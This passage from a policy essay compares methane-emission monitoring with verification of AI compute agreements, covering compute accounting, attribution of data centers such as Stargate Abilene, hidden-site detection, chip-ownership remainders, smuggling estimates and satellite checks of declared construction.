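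One false alarm in 8.8 hours is good for a single chip, but at that rate a site with 67,000 chips, about the number in the 100-megawatt example, would produce roughly 7,600 an hour. One alarm is too little data to estimate the rate reliably, but inspectors would still have to combine evidence from many chips or monitor only a sample.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets the goal of identifying the models, data and code that an operator used, not only labeling each chip. It proposes security features that make chips log their work, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would provide separate evidence. The paper treats satellite images only as a supplement, and warns that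 operators could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. That connection would be fast enough to send text to users, but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to read the operator's code.

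Much of this information would go into what both works call compute accounting. The operator declares how it used its chips, inspectors verify the declaration, and the unverified chip time must be too little for a forbidden run. Over 90 days, the 100-megawatt site could do at most about $10^{27}$ FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of $10^{26}$ FLOP there, inspectors would have to verify at least 90% of the chip time, assuming the rest ran at its peak. Verifying 95% would leave $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is below the limit. But ten such sites would together leave $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, enough for a developer able to train across all of them to complete a run five times the limit.

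## Attribution: who answers for a plume or a training run

The fifth premise is that outsiders can name who answers for a source. For methane, an analyst has to take three steps, from the plume to the point it comes from, then to the equipment there, and then to the company that operates it. For AI, the analyst has to take seven, from the building to the landowner, the data center operator, the chip owner, the tenant who rents the chips, the developer, the model and finally the training run. Each step needs its own evidence. If each step were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, the analyst would get the whole methane chain right 73% of the time and the whole AI chain right 48% of the time.

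Real chains are less regular than that. One company can fill several roles, as Meta does when it trains its own models on its own chips, and one document can establish several links. The chain is longest when companies rent from others, as OpenAI and Anthropic do on a large scale.

### From a plume to an operator

Area mappers, the satellites that cover whole regions, can't identify an individual source, which is the first step in attribution. Veldman and colleagues put the mappers' pixels at 1 to 10 kilometers on a side, and each pixel averages all the sources inside it into one reading. Point-source imagers have pixels of 20 to 60 meters. According to EESI, the mappers return every one to five days and show where to point the imagers.

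Methane plumes are hard to attribute in a crowded oil field. Suppose the wells are 400 meters apart and belong to five companies. A pixel 5 kilometers on a side would cover about 150 wells, and nobody could divide its reading among the companies. A Tanager satellite can place a source within a 50-meter circle, which would contain at most one well. That is enough to name the operator if ownership records are current, unless the circle also contains another company's pipeline or compressor. Then someone has to inspect the site with a handheld camera to find the leak.

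Operators can often find the exact source of a plume themselves, as they did for most of the plumes that California's air regulator reported to them. The regulator only had to send each report to the right company.

### From a building to a training run

Satellite images show where a building is and roughly when it was built. According to Epoch AI, applications for air quality permits often give the address, the number of planned buildings and the facility's owner. To identify the chip owner and the tenant, analysts mostly depend on company statements and press reports.

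Epoch AI's database identifies chip users less often than chip owners. A guide to the database, written when it covered 96 sites, lists an owner for 86 of them and a user for 71. The database also has 248 records of particular batches of chips, and only 161 of those list a user. Epoch AI labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and the counts appear to include the speculative ones.

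Epoch AI's database lists Google as the owner of the chips at Google's Omaha site, but lists Google DeepMind, the company's own AI lab, only as a speculative user. Globaia (2026), which republishes the database, covers two sites of the cloud company CoreWeave, one in Georgia and one in Norway. At both, CoreWeave's ownership of the chips is marked confident and OpenAI's use of them speculative. A Microsoft site in San Antonio has no user listed.

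Shared buildings also interfere with measurement. In Atlanta, xAI is one of several tenants in a building, so Epoch AI can't estimate xAI's share from the cooling equipment. The figure of about 12,400 chips comes from a news outlet's report on documents submitted to a local development authority.

Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data center sometimes doesn't reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because the rental arrangement for any given site is "often secret". An earlier version of this statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, read "sometimes secret". The one-word change is weak evidence of a trend, but the later wording rests on more cases, because Epoch AI's estimated coverage of the world's AI compute rose from 15% to 46% between the two versions.

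### Stargate Abilene

Stargate is a $500 billion data center program involving OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Its most advanced site, in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings and 824 megawatts of IT power. The table draws on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Robb's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (2025), and Siegler, who quotes a report by The Information.

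| Link | At Abilene | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Eight data center buildings | Satellite images |
| Land | Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure | Interview with Lancium's chief executive |
| Data center operator | Crusoe, which built the site; Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure own part of the project | Company announcements and press |
| Chip owner | Oracle, which leases the site for 15 years | Company statements and press |
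| Tenant | OpenAI | Company statements |
| Developer | OpenAI | Company statements |
| Model | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's announcement |
| Training run | Size, dates and number of chips not in the announcement | Would need OpenAI's or Oracle's records |

Only the first row comes from images. On a satellite image of the site, Epoch AI labels the buildings, substation, on-site power, backup power and cooling, but no companies. The images are more useful for dates. A state filing gave 24 December 2025 as the expected completion date for work on the second building's data halls. In the images, the building looked unfinished in September and finished by mid-January, which supports the filing. Oracle settled the status of the fifth and sixth buildings in September 2026, when it told investors that it had delivered six of the eight to its customer.

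The terms "developer" and "operator" are also ambiguous. Robb calls Lancium the site's developer, Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* calls Crusoe the developer, and in AI policy the developer is OpenAI. Cleanview lists Crusoe as the operator, but Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said Oracle was in charge of operating the supercomputer. If a law put a duty on "the operator" without defining the term, Crusoe and Oracle could each say it meant the other.

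Abilene also has an attribution problem similar to that of the crowded oil field. OpenAI had planned to expand the site but changed its mind, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe for the adjacent 900-megawatt site. Satellite images will show two groups of data centers by the same builder on neighboring land. Sharper images would help with attribution in the oil field but not at Abilene, where contracts determine which customer uses which data centers.

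The link between Abilene and a model comes from a single sentence in OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (29 April 2026), which says that the company trained GPT-5.5 there, on Oracle's cloud. That sentence doesn't reveal the size of the run. By Epoch AI's dates, only two buildings were fully operational at the time. If all their chips had worked on GPT-5.5 at 40% of peak from the day each building opened until the announcement, the total would have been about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. The real run could have been a small fraction of that, and OpenAI might also have used other sites.

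### Which party the rule needs

No regulator needs to establish all eight links, because the company responsible depends on the rule. A permit for gas turbines or backup generators applies to whoever runs them, which at Abilene appears to be Crusoe. A duty to report large clusters fits Oracle, which owns the chips. A training threshold has to apply to OpenAI, because OpenAI decides what to train and for how long. Permits and images may therefore be enough for a rule on power supply, but a rule on training needs the links with the weakest public evidence.

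Attribution is harder when cloud customers rent chips in another country. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes a plan, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, for ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia. The chips would belong to Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani says its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. The cluster would cost about $2.5 billion, and Aolani had roughly $100 million of hardware at the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* notes that it was unclear who was paying.

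A satellite might find the building, but nothing on its roof would connect it to ByteDance. Under a training threshold, ByteDance would be the party to address. The Malaysian government has authority over the building and the chips in it, but ByteDance is headquartered in another country and could direct the training run from there. Even the host government may have to learn from newspapers who the users are. In June 2025, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), Malaysia was checking press reports that the country was being used to evade US export controls. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese engineers flew in with hard drives full of data for building AI.

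US export rules are an example of a government picking the wrong link. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a licence requirement dating from 2023 covers companies headquartered in China and other listed countries, wherever they operate. The requirement depends on who receives the chips, which in this case would be Aolani, so the location of ByteDance's headquarters didn't matter. Nvidia said the rules allowed such arrangements "by design".

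In November 2026 the Commerce Department changed the licensing test to depend on the customer. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that suppliers will need a license for any data center, anywhere, that serves companies headquartered in those countries above 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, or a little over 1 megawatt of IT power. ByteDance's planned cluster would be about 100 times the threshold, but a site just above it would be far too small to recognize from orbit.

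Knowing who the customer is isn't always enough either. The new rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies, and ByteDance is a social media company. An official would have to know what the chips were used for as well as who rented them. In practice this information has to come from the cloud provider. A US licence policy published in the Federal Register in January 2026 already relies on providers this way for some chips sold to China, requiring the recipient to screen its remote users.

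### Frontier developers and the press

Supporters of outside monitoring can reasonably reply that only a few companies train frontier models and that their largest sites attract reporters, investors and local opposition, whereas an oil field can have many operators that no newspaper follows. In Epoch AI's latest list of 99 sites, the five largest by IT power all have a named chip owner: SpaceXAI (as Epoch AI now lists xAI), Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. These five sites have 28% of the listed IT power. In 2025, Epoch AI could already name a developer or cloud company for each of the five sites it expected to reach a gigawatt in 2026.

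An official could look up whom to call about a gigawatt data center in the United States, while tracing a methane plume that appears between two companies' equipment might require a site visit. Guesses about who is using the data center are also more reliable if only a handful of developers could use a site of that size, because an analyst can rule some out by where they are known to have contracts.

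Outsiders may not know who is using even a very large data center. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with 473 megawatts of IT power and about 584,000 H100-equivalents. It ranked fifth by power in a slightly earlier version of Epoch AI's list. DayOne runs the facility, but Epoch AI gives the chip owner as unknown and lists no user. At 40% of its peak, the site could do about $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 90 days. Outsiders don't know whether that capacity serves one developer or many unrelated customers.

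The share of named owners is also high partly because Epoch AI relies on news and company announcements, which tend to name the companies involved. A site that nobody has written about is left off the list, not counted as having an unknown owner. A developer who wanted to hide a training run would have good reason to avoid the publicity that makes other owners easy to identify.

A guess about which company is responsible is enough to justify a question, though not a penalty. Companies in the chain usually have contracts with the companies next to them, so an official with legal power over one can ask it to name the next. In Georgia, a US regulator with that power could ask CoreWeave who rents its chips, and it wouldn't matter much if the guess about OpenAI was wrong. Officials could also start with chip sales records. At Nusajaya, the obvious company to ask is DayOne, but an official in Washington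 or Brussels would probably need Malaysia's help to get an answer.

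## Hidden data centers and the count of AI chips

The sixth premise is that if a search finds nothing, little is there. This is roughly true for methane once researchers know how often a survey misses a source, because the missed sources resemble the ones it finds. The premise is much weaker for AI, because anyone breaking an agreement would have a reason to hide the site. Counting chips is a partial substitute for searching. If outsiders know how many chips the factories have made and who holds most of them, they can use the number unaccounted for as an upper limit on hidden compute without finding a building. At present, that limit is far too high to rule out a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

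### What an empty search is worth

Hardly anyone tries to hide a methane leak. In California's aircraft surveys, the causes that operators identified were all either unnoticed faults or permitted releases. If a survey detects half of all sources of a certain size and finds 40, there are probably about 80 in total.

That correction doesn't work for hidden data centers. The sites in Epoch AI's database are mostly ones that companies announced or local governments issued permits for, and they say little about a site whose owner avoided both. An empty search still counts for something, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

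$$P(\text{hidden site}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{h(1-p)}{h(1-p)+(1-h)}$$

Here $h$ is the probability of a hidden site before the search, and $p$ is the probability that the search would find it. If $h$ is 20% and $p$ is 90%, an empty search lowers the probability of a hidden site to about 2%. If concealment reduces $p$ to 30%, the probability falls only to 15%.

Researchers can measure the probability $p$ of detecting a methane release by releasing gas in blind tests. For a hidden data center, $p$ depends on how hard the builder tries to conceal it and how well the builder understands the search. A detection rate measured on ordinary data centers is therefore likely to be too high for hidden ones.

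*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, concludes that actively hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as partly effective against a hidden site of 100,000 and ineffective against one of 10,000. They expect satellites to find sites of either size if no one is hiding them.

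The paper says that the range of what is possible under concealment "carries large uncertainty", that it doesn't investigate this range enough, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect. The phrase "cannot be ruled out" also doesn't give a probability. Nobody has tested the judgment against a concealed site, and the paper doesn't claim that any such site exists.

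Sites in this range could exceed the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act within 90 days. Running at 40% of peak for that long, 10,000 H100s could do about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, six times the threshold, and 100,000 could do ten times as much.

### From factories to owners

Hiding a building doesn't change how many chips exist, and the chips come from very few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and one, ASML, makes the lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

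Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips these companies have sold, mainly from revenue and average prices. The estimate is best for Nvidia, which has also disclosed some shipment totals, and weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips. For most chip types, the uncertainty range runs from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Nvidia says that roughly half of its data center revenue comes from hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies that are its largest customers. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. It estimates CoreWeave's holdings from the company's financial disclosures.

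Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from this work: 20.2 million chips in total, of which 15.7 million are traced to an owning company and 4.5 million are not. They call the units chips, but the figures are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million of these to Google, or a quarter of the total.

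The number of physical chips is smaller than the number of H100-equivalents, since many newer chips count as more than one H100. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* counts as 2 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's ownership data also shows how the 15.7 million is made up:

| Owner at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
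|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave and xAI | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese customers, through official channels | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

The first two rows add up to the traced 15.7 million, and the last two to the remaining 4.5 million.

### What the remainder rules out

If $T$ is the total, $K$ the part accounted for and $H$ the hidden compute, then

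$$H \le T-K$$

The inequality holds wherever the hidden chips are and however well someone has disguised the building. With these figures, the world's hidden data centers together could contain at most 4.5 million H100-equivalents, if the estimates are right and the known owners aren't hiding anything.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the real limit is lower. They expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million with more work, leaving "on the order of a million". This is plausible because most of the owners in the last row of the table are probably ordinary businesses. Epoch AI thinks the dozens of smaller AI cloud companies, such as Nebius and Lambda, are the largest group. Others include research laboratories and companies that buy chips for their own use, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. But the figure of a million is a guess, because nobody has done the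 further tracing.

It is also about the size of a modest error in the ownership estimates. If the five largest owners held 66% of the total instead of 71%, the remainder would grow by a million. Epoch AI estimates most of their holdings from shares of revenue, which Nvidia describes in phrases such as "approximately 50%". Chips "traced to an owner" are therefore chips that a statistical model assigned to that owner, and nobody has counted them in the owner's buildings.

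Even a limit of one million H100-equivalents would leave room for a hidden site larger than the largest known AI data center, which had about 760,000 in May 2026. The limit would have been more useful for ruling out a hidden program as large as a leading developer's, since OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. To rule out a single hidden site of 100,000, the accounting would have to cover 99.5% of the 20.2 million, or 99.95% for a site of 10,000.

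The answer also depends on who is checking. A US official might be satisfied to know that Microsoft or Google owns a chip, but a Chinese official checking American compliance with a treaty would not be, because those companies could be running the forbidden project. The Chinese official would count in $K$ only chips shown to be at a declared site and in permitted use, so the limit would start much higher than 4.5 million.

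Delays in installation make it harder to account for chips by location. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running in data centers by then. The other 4 to 8 million were probably waiting for installation or still on their way. They would look the same as hidden chips in a location-based account until they arrived.

According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents. If sales stayed on that trend, the total grew to about 40 million by the end of September 2026. With the same ownership shares, the remainder would now be nearly 9 million. To rule out a hidden site of 100,000, the accounting would have to cover 99.75% of the total.

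Epoch AI's total covers five chip families and leaves out smaller ones, such as the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, as well as chips sold before 2022. It also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. The missing chips probably make little difference to the world total, but they have to be counted for a limit that must be accurate to half a percent.

### Methane in the air and chips from the factory

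Methane researchers also compare a total with the sum of its parts. The satellite-based total for the Permian Basin was far above the bottom-up estimate, so researchers could tell that the estimate had missed a lot of methane, but not which wells it came from. The chip remainder likewise gives the number of chips unaccounted for but not their location.

The main difference is the number of sources. Methane comes from too many wells, pipes, mines, landfills, cattle and wetlands to meter them all, while AI chips come from a few factories whose operators know how many they have made. In principle, a regulator could get a nearly exact total by recording every chip as it leaves the factory, and could then follow each one to a data center.

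But the methane total has the advantage of not depending on what operators report. Epoch AI's chip total depends on what chip companies tell their investors, and most of the chips traced to owners are calculated as a percentage of that total. A gap between two independent methane figures is evidence of under-reporting, whereas the chip remainder is only the number of chips that the largest known owners don't hold.

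Some checks on the chip total are more independent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. If a designer used parts for many more chips than it reported selling, the discrepancy might show up in these estimates.

Customs records provide another check, because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan. From these records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips rather than computing power, since China relies more on weaker chips.

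The customs-based figure of 10% is higher than Epoch AI's figure of just over 5% for Chinese companies' official purchases by the end of 2025. I would expect some gap because the figures cover different periods, and the first counts chips by location while the second counts them by owner. Smuggled chips could account for much of the rest of the gap.

### Chips that left the books

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can leave the known supply chain, even though only a few companies make them.

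The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is a small-scale example of chip accounting. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference doesn't show whether the other 50,000 went to China or were somewhere else. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

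Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world total, whereas a hidden site of 100,000 would require only half a percent to be missing. Epoch AI assumes that most of the smuggled chips passed through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies, so they would come mostly from the last row of the table of owners.

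The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of them from two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form:

$$\text{smuggled}\approx\frac{\text{alleged}\times\text{share that is accurate}}{\text{share detected}}$$

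These estimates assume that 80% of the alleged total is accurate. If authorities and journalists detect 25% of smuggling, the true total is about 900,000. If they detect 80%, it is about 280,000, and if they detect 10%, it is 2.3 million. Epoch AI's own central figure from this method is 530,000, which is lower than 900,000 because Epoch AI also discounts individual cases such as Megaspeed.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based its central value of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. Methane researchers also correct for missed sources, but they base the correction on blind tests.

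For its second method, Epoch AI estimates the market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it uses 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips each. The middle of those ranges gives around 120,000 chips. Epoch AI then raises the estimate somewhat to include buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 and 2025 together, this method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

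Two earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. One is from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The other is by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
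| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's market method closely follows the CNAS model, so an error in the assumed sales per seller would affect all three.

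Trade statistics are a more independent source. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of about $3 billion. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. That is consistent with Epoch AI's range if Malaysia is one of several smuggling routes.

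*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the newest and highest figure: more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If this refers to IT power, it is roughly 1.0 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, depending on the chips. The paper gives no range. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data, and the figure probably includes much of 2026, which the other estimates don't.

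Part of their evidence is that factories have shipped many more chips than data centers outside China report having installed. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but so would chips waiting for installation. They also cite trade records in which China reports importing Taiwanese servers worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending there. They explain that much of this mismatch arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them.

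The prices are stronger evidence. Servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the shipments visible in public trade data are worth about $11 billion or more for 2026. If all of these shipments were AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, they would contain around 600,000 H100-equivalents in one year, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates for the previous two years combined.

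### Checking where a chip is

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". It gives three reasons: the supply chain is narrow, secret sites may be hard to find, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could count the chips in person, or each chip could report its own location.

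A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after time $t$ sets a maximum distance:

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Light covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 5 milliseconds is no more than 750 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. The area within 750 kilometers of a server in Kuala Lumpur includes Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand, but not China. Using several servers can narrow the area further. A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, and a chip across the street might seem to be hundreds of kilometers away.

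The reply also has to come from the right chip, which proves its identity with a secret key. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (March 2026) warns that current chips don't protect this key well enough against a well-resourced attacker. If someone obtained the key, the reply would no longer be evidence of the chip's location. The method may therefore be useful against ordinary smugglers before it is good enough to verify a treaty between major powers.

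Manufacturers could build location checks into new chips, but chips already in use would need extra hardware, and somebody would have to find them to install it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip came under control, a search for hidden sites would be necessary only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Those chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's compute, but they could still do as much calculation as before, and better training methods could produce more capable models from the same amount of calculation.

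When a registered chip stops replying to location checks, officials know which chip it is and who last had it, and they can ask the owner. They have no such lead when a satellite search misses a hidden data center, because nobody knows there is anything to explain. But a silent chip may only be broken or switched off. If 1% of a registered stock of 20 million H100-equivalents were silent at any time, that would be 200,000, twice the size of the hidden site in question. Officials would have to account for at least half of those before they could rule out such a site.

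## Satellite images as a check on declared data centers

Most of the objections so far concern what outsiders can learn from images alone. Supporters of satellite monitoring can reasonably reply that images don't have to reveal a training run if they are used to check what an owner has already declared. Suppose a company declares that it owns a data center at a given address, with four buildings, 100 megawatts of IT power and a stated number of chips. The analyst then only has to look for contradictions between the images and the declaration.

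This test is better at exposing false declarations than at confirming true ones. If the image shows six buildings, or cooling equipment for 300 megawatts, the declaration is probably wrong or incomplete. If it shows four buildings and roughly the right equipment, everything the company reported about the inside could still be false. The test can also miss moderate understatements, because estimates of IT power from cooling equipment can easily be off by a factor of 1.4. A site with 140 megawatts might look like one with 100. The extra 40 megawatts could run about 27,000 H100s. They could complete a training run of about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 90 days if each ran at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed of $1.979 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s.

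### Khazna's announcements and the images of Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists tried this kind of test on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, using company announcements as the declarations. According to Khazna Data Centers' *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024), the company planned 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. The Federation compared Khazna's announcements with eight images from free sources, taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

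| Khazna's announcement | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: ground broken | 14 October 2024: site perimeter laid out and soil disturbed | Supported |
| October 2024: operational by the third quarter of 2025 | 22 August 2025: steel frame still incomplete | Not feasible by then |
| April 2025: steel structures complete | 28 May and 10 June 2025: foundation work continuing; 22 August: no frame at the eastern end | Refuted for the whole building's frame |
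| April 2025: initial phase due in December 2026 | 13 November 2025: roof well advanced | Plausible |

The steel claim is the most useful of the four. Onyeagoro (2025) reported in *Khazna Breaks Ground on Two New AI-Ready Data Centers in Abu Dhabi* that the steel structures were "now complete", and MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* carried the same claim. Both reports drew on Khazna's own announcement, so the second doesn't corroborate the first.

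The Federation relies heavily on an image from 3 April 2025, in which large parts of the foundation are missing. It was taken 18 days before the announcement of 21 April, so it can't rule out very fast work in between. The later images are better evidence. In May and June, builders were still covering a dark foundation layer with what looks like concrete. In August, four months after the announcement, thin metal supports stood over most of the building, but the eastern end was still bare.

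These images refute the natural reading of the claim, that the frame of the whole building was standing in April. But the Federation accepts that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". For example, the company might have meant only the steel for the initial phase, which it mentioned in the same sentence. The images can't show why Khazna made the claim. The Federation suggests that the company was being optimistic or wanted to appear ahead of schedule, but a loosely worded press release would explain the evidence equally well.

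The original schedule was ambiguous too. Khazna announced that the site was on track for completion in 15 months and would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but 15 months from the announcement would be January 2026. Either some halls were to open before the building was complete, or Khazna was counting the 15 months from an earlier date.

By April 2025 the company was saying it would complete an "initial project phase" in December 2026, more than a year after the original opening target. The delay to the full 100 megawatts may be longer, because Khazna didn't say how much of the site the phase included. The Federation considers the new date more realistic, since most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The images support the conclusion that the first schedule was too fast, but the company disclosed the delay itself, in the same announcement as the steel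 claim.

### Heim and Pilz on the limits of images

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that satellite images would help much in tracking the spread of computing power, because the images show so little about the chips and their power use. The Federation replies that images are still valuable for independently verifying construction and visible equipment.

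This reply mostly changes the task without disputing the doubts. Ajman is a good example of the Federation's task because a steel frame is visible from above, but it does not show whether anyone could count the chips that will go inside. The two sides disagree more directly about power, but the range of 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus is too wide to check a declaration closely.

A declaration partly answers Heim and Pilz's objection, because the owner would supply the figures that an analyst can't extract. Someone still has to check those figures, and an analyst can use satellite images to do so only indirectly, by comparing the visible power and cooling equipment with what the declared chips would need.

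The Federation concedes that images work poorly for finding data centers from scratch or following their operation. Once a building is finished, little changes outside apart from vehicles coming and going. An owner could later replace the chips with much faster ones, as the estimates for Google's Omaha buildings illustrate, and the site might look the same. The best time to check a declaration by satellite is therefore during construction, before any training takes place.

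### Declared and undeclared compute

Heim is also one of the authors of *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which gives satellite images a minor role. Its framework covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Organizations would have to declare both the large clusters they own and how they use them. Inspectors would then have four things to establish:

| What inspectors must establish | Example of a violation | What satellite images can contribute |
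|---|---|---|
| The declared uses are described accurately | A company reports a training run as inference | Very little |
| The declared uses follow the rules | A company honestly declares a model that lacks a required approval | Nothing |
| Declared clusters have no undeclared uses | A company trains a secret model on chips it reports as idle | At most, signs that the site is running |
| There are no undeclared clusters | A company hides chips at another site, or in a concealed room at a known one | Suspicious buildings for inspectors to visit |

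The paper places satellite images only in the last row, which is a different use from the one at Ajman, where the location was known. Checking a declared building helps verify the declaration of ownership, which inspectors need as a starting point, but it reveals little about how the compute is used.

The framework also explains why good checks on declared sites aren't enough. A violator who knows the chances of being caught will choose the least risky method, so the overall probability of detection is approximately

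$$P = \min(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4)$$

where each $p$ is the probability of detecting one of the four kinds of violation. If inspectors would catch the first three 90% of the time but a hidden cluster only 30% of the time, the system's detection rate is about 30%. Raising the first three to 99% would leave it at 30%. The formula assumes that the violator uses a single method. Someone could also combine several small violations, each below the size that inspectors look for.

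The paper proposes six layers of verification to cover all four. Chip logs would show what the chips ran, and data intercepted between chips would show whether their work matches the declaration. Measurements such as power use would help show whether the declared work accounts for all the available compute. The three personnel layers (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies) could also expose hidden sites. The agencies wouldn't need the suspected country's cooperation.

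In principle, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, and using several would protect against the failure of one. The personnel layers are closest to being ready, but it is unclear how well they would work, since a violator could involve only a few loyal people. Keeping a large project to so few people would be difficult today, as the published contributor lists for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini contain 287, 529 and 1,254 names.

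The paper describes 15 supplementary methods, including satellite images, as either too limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. But evasion can help the other layers detect a data center. A developer who built one underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees could report it. An underground site or a disguised building is more likely, but would still tend to cost more and involve more people than building in the open.

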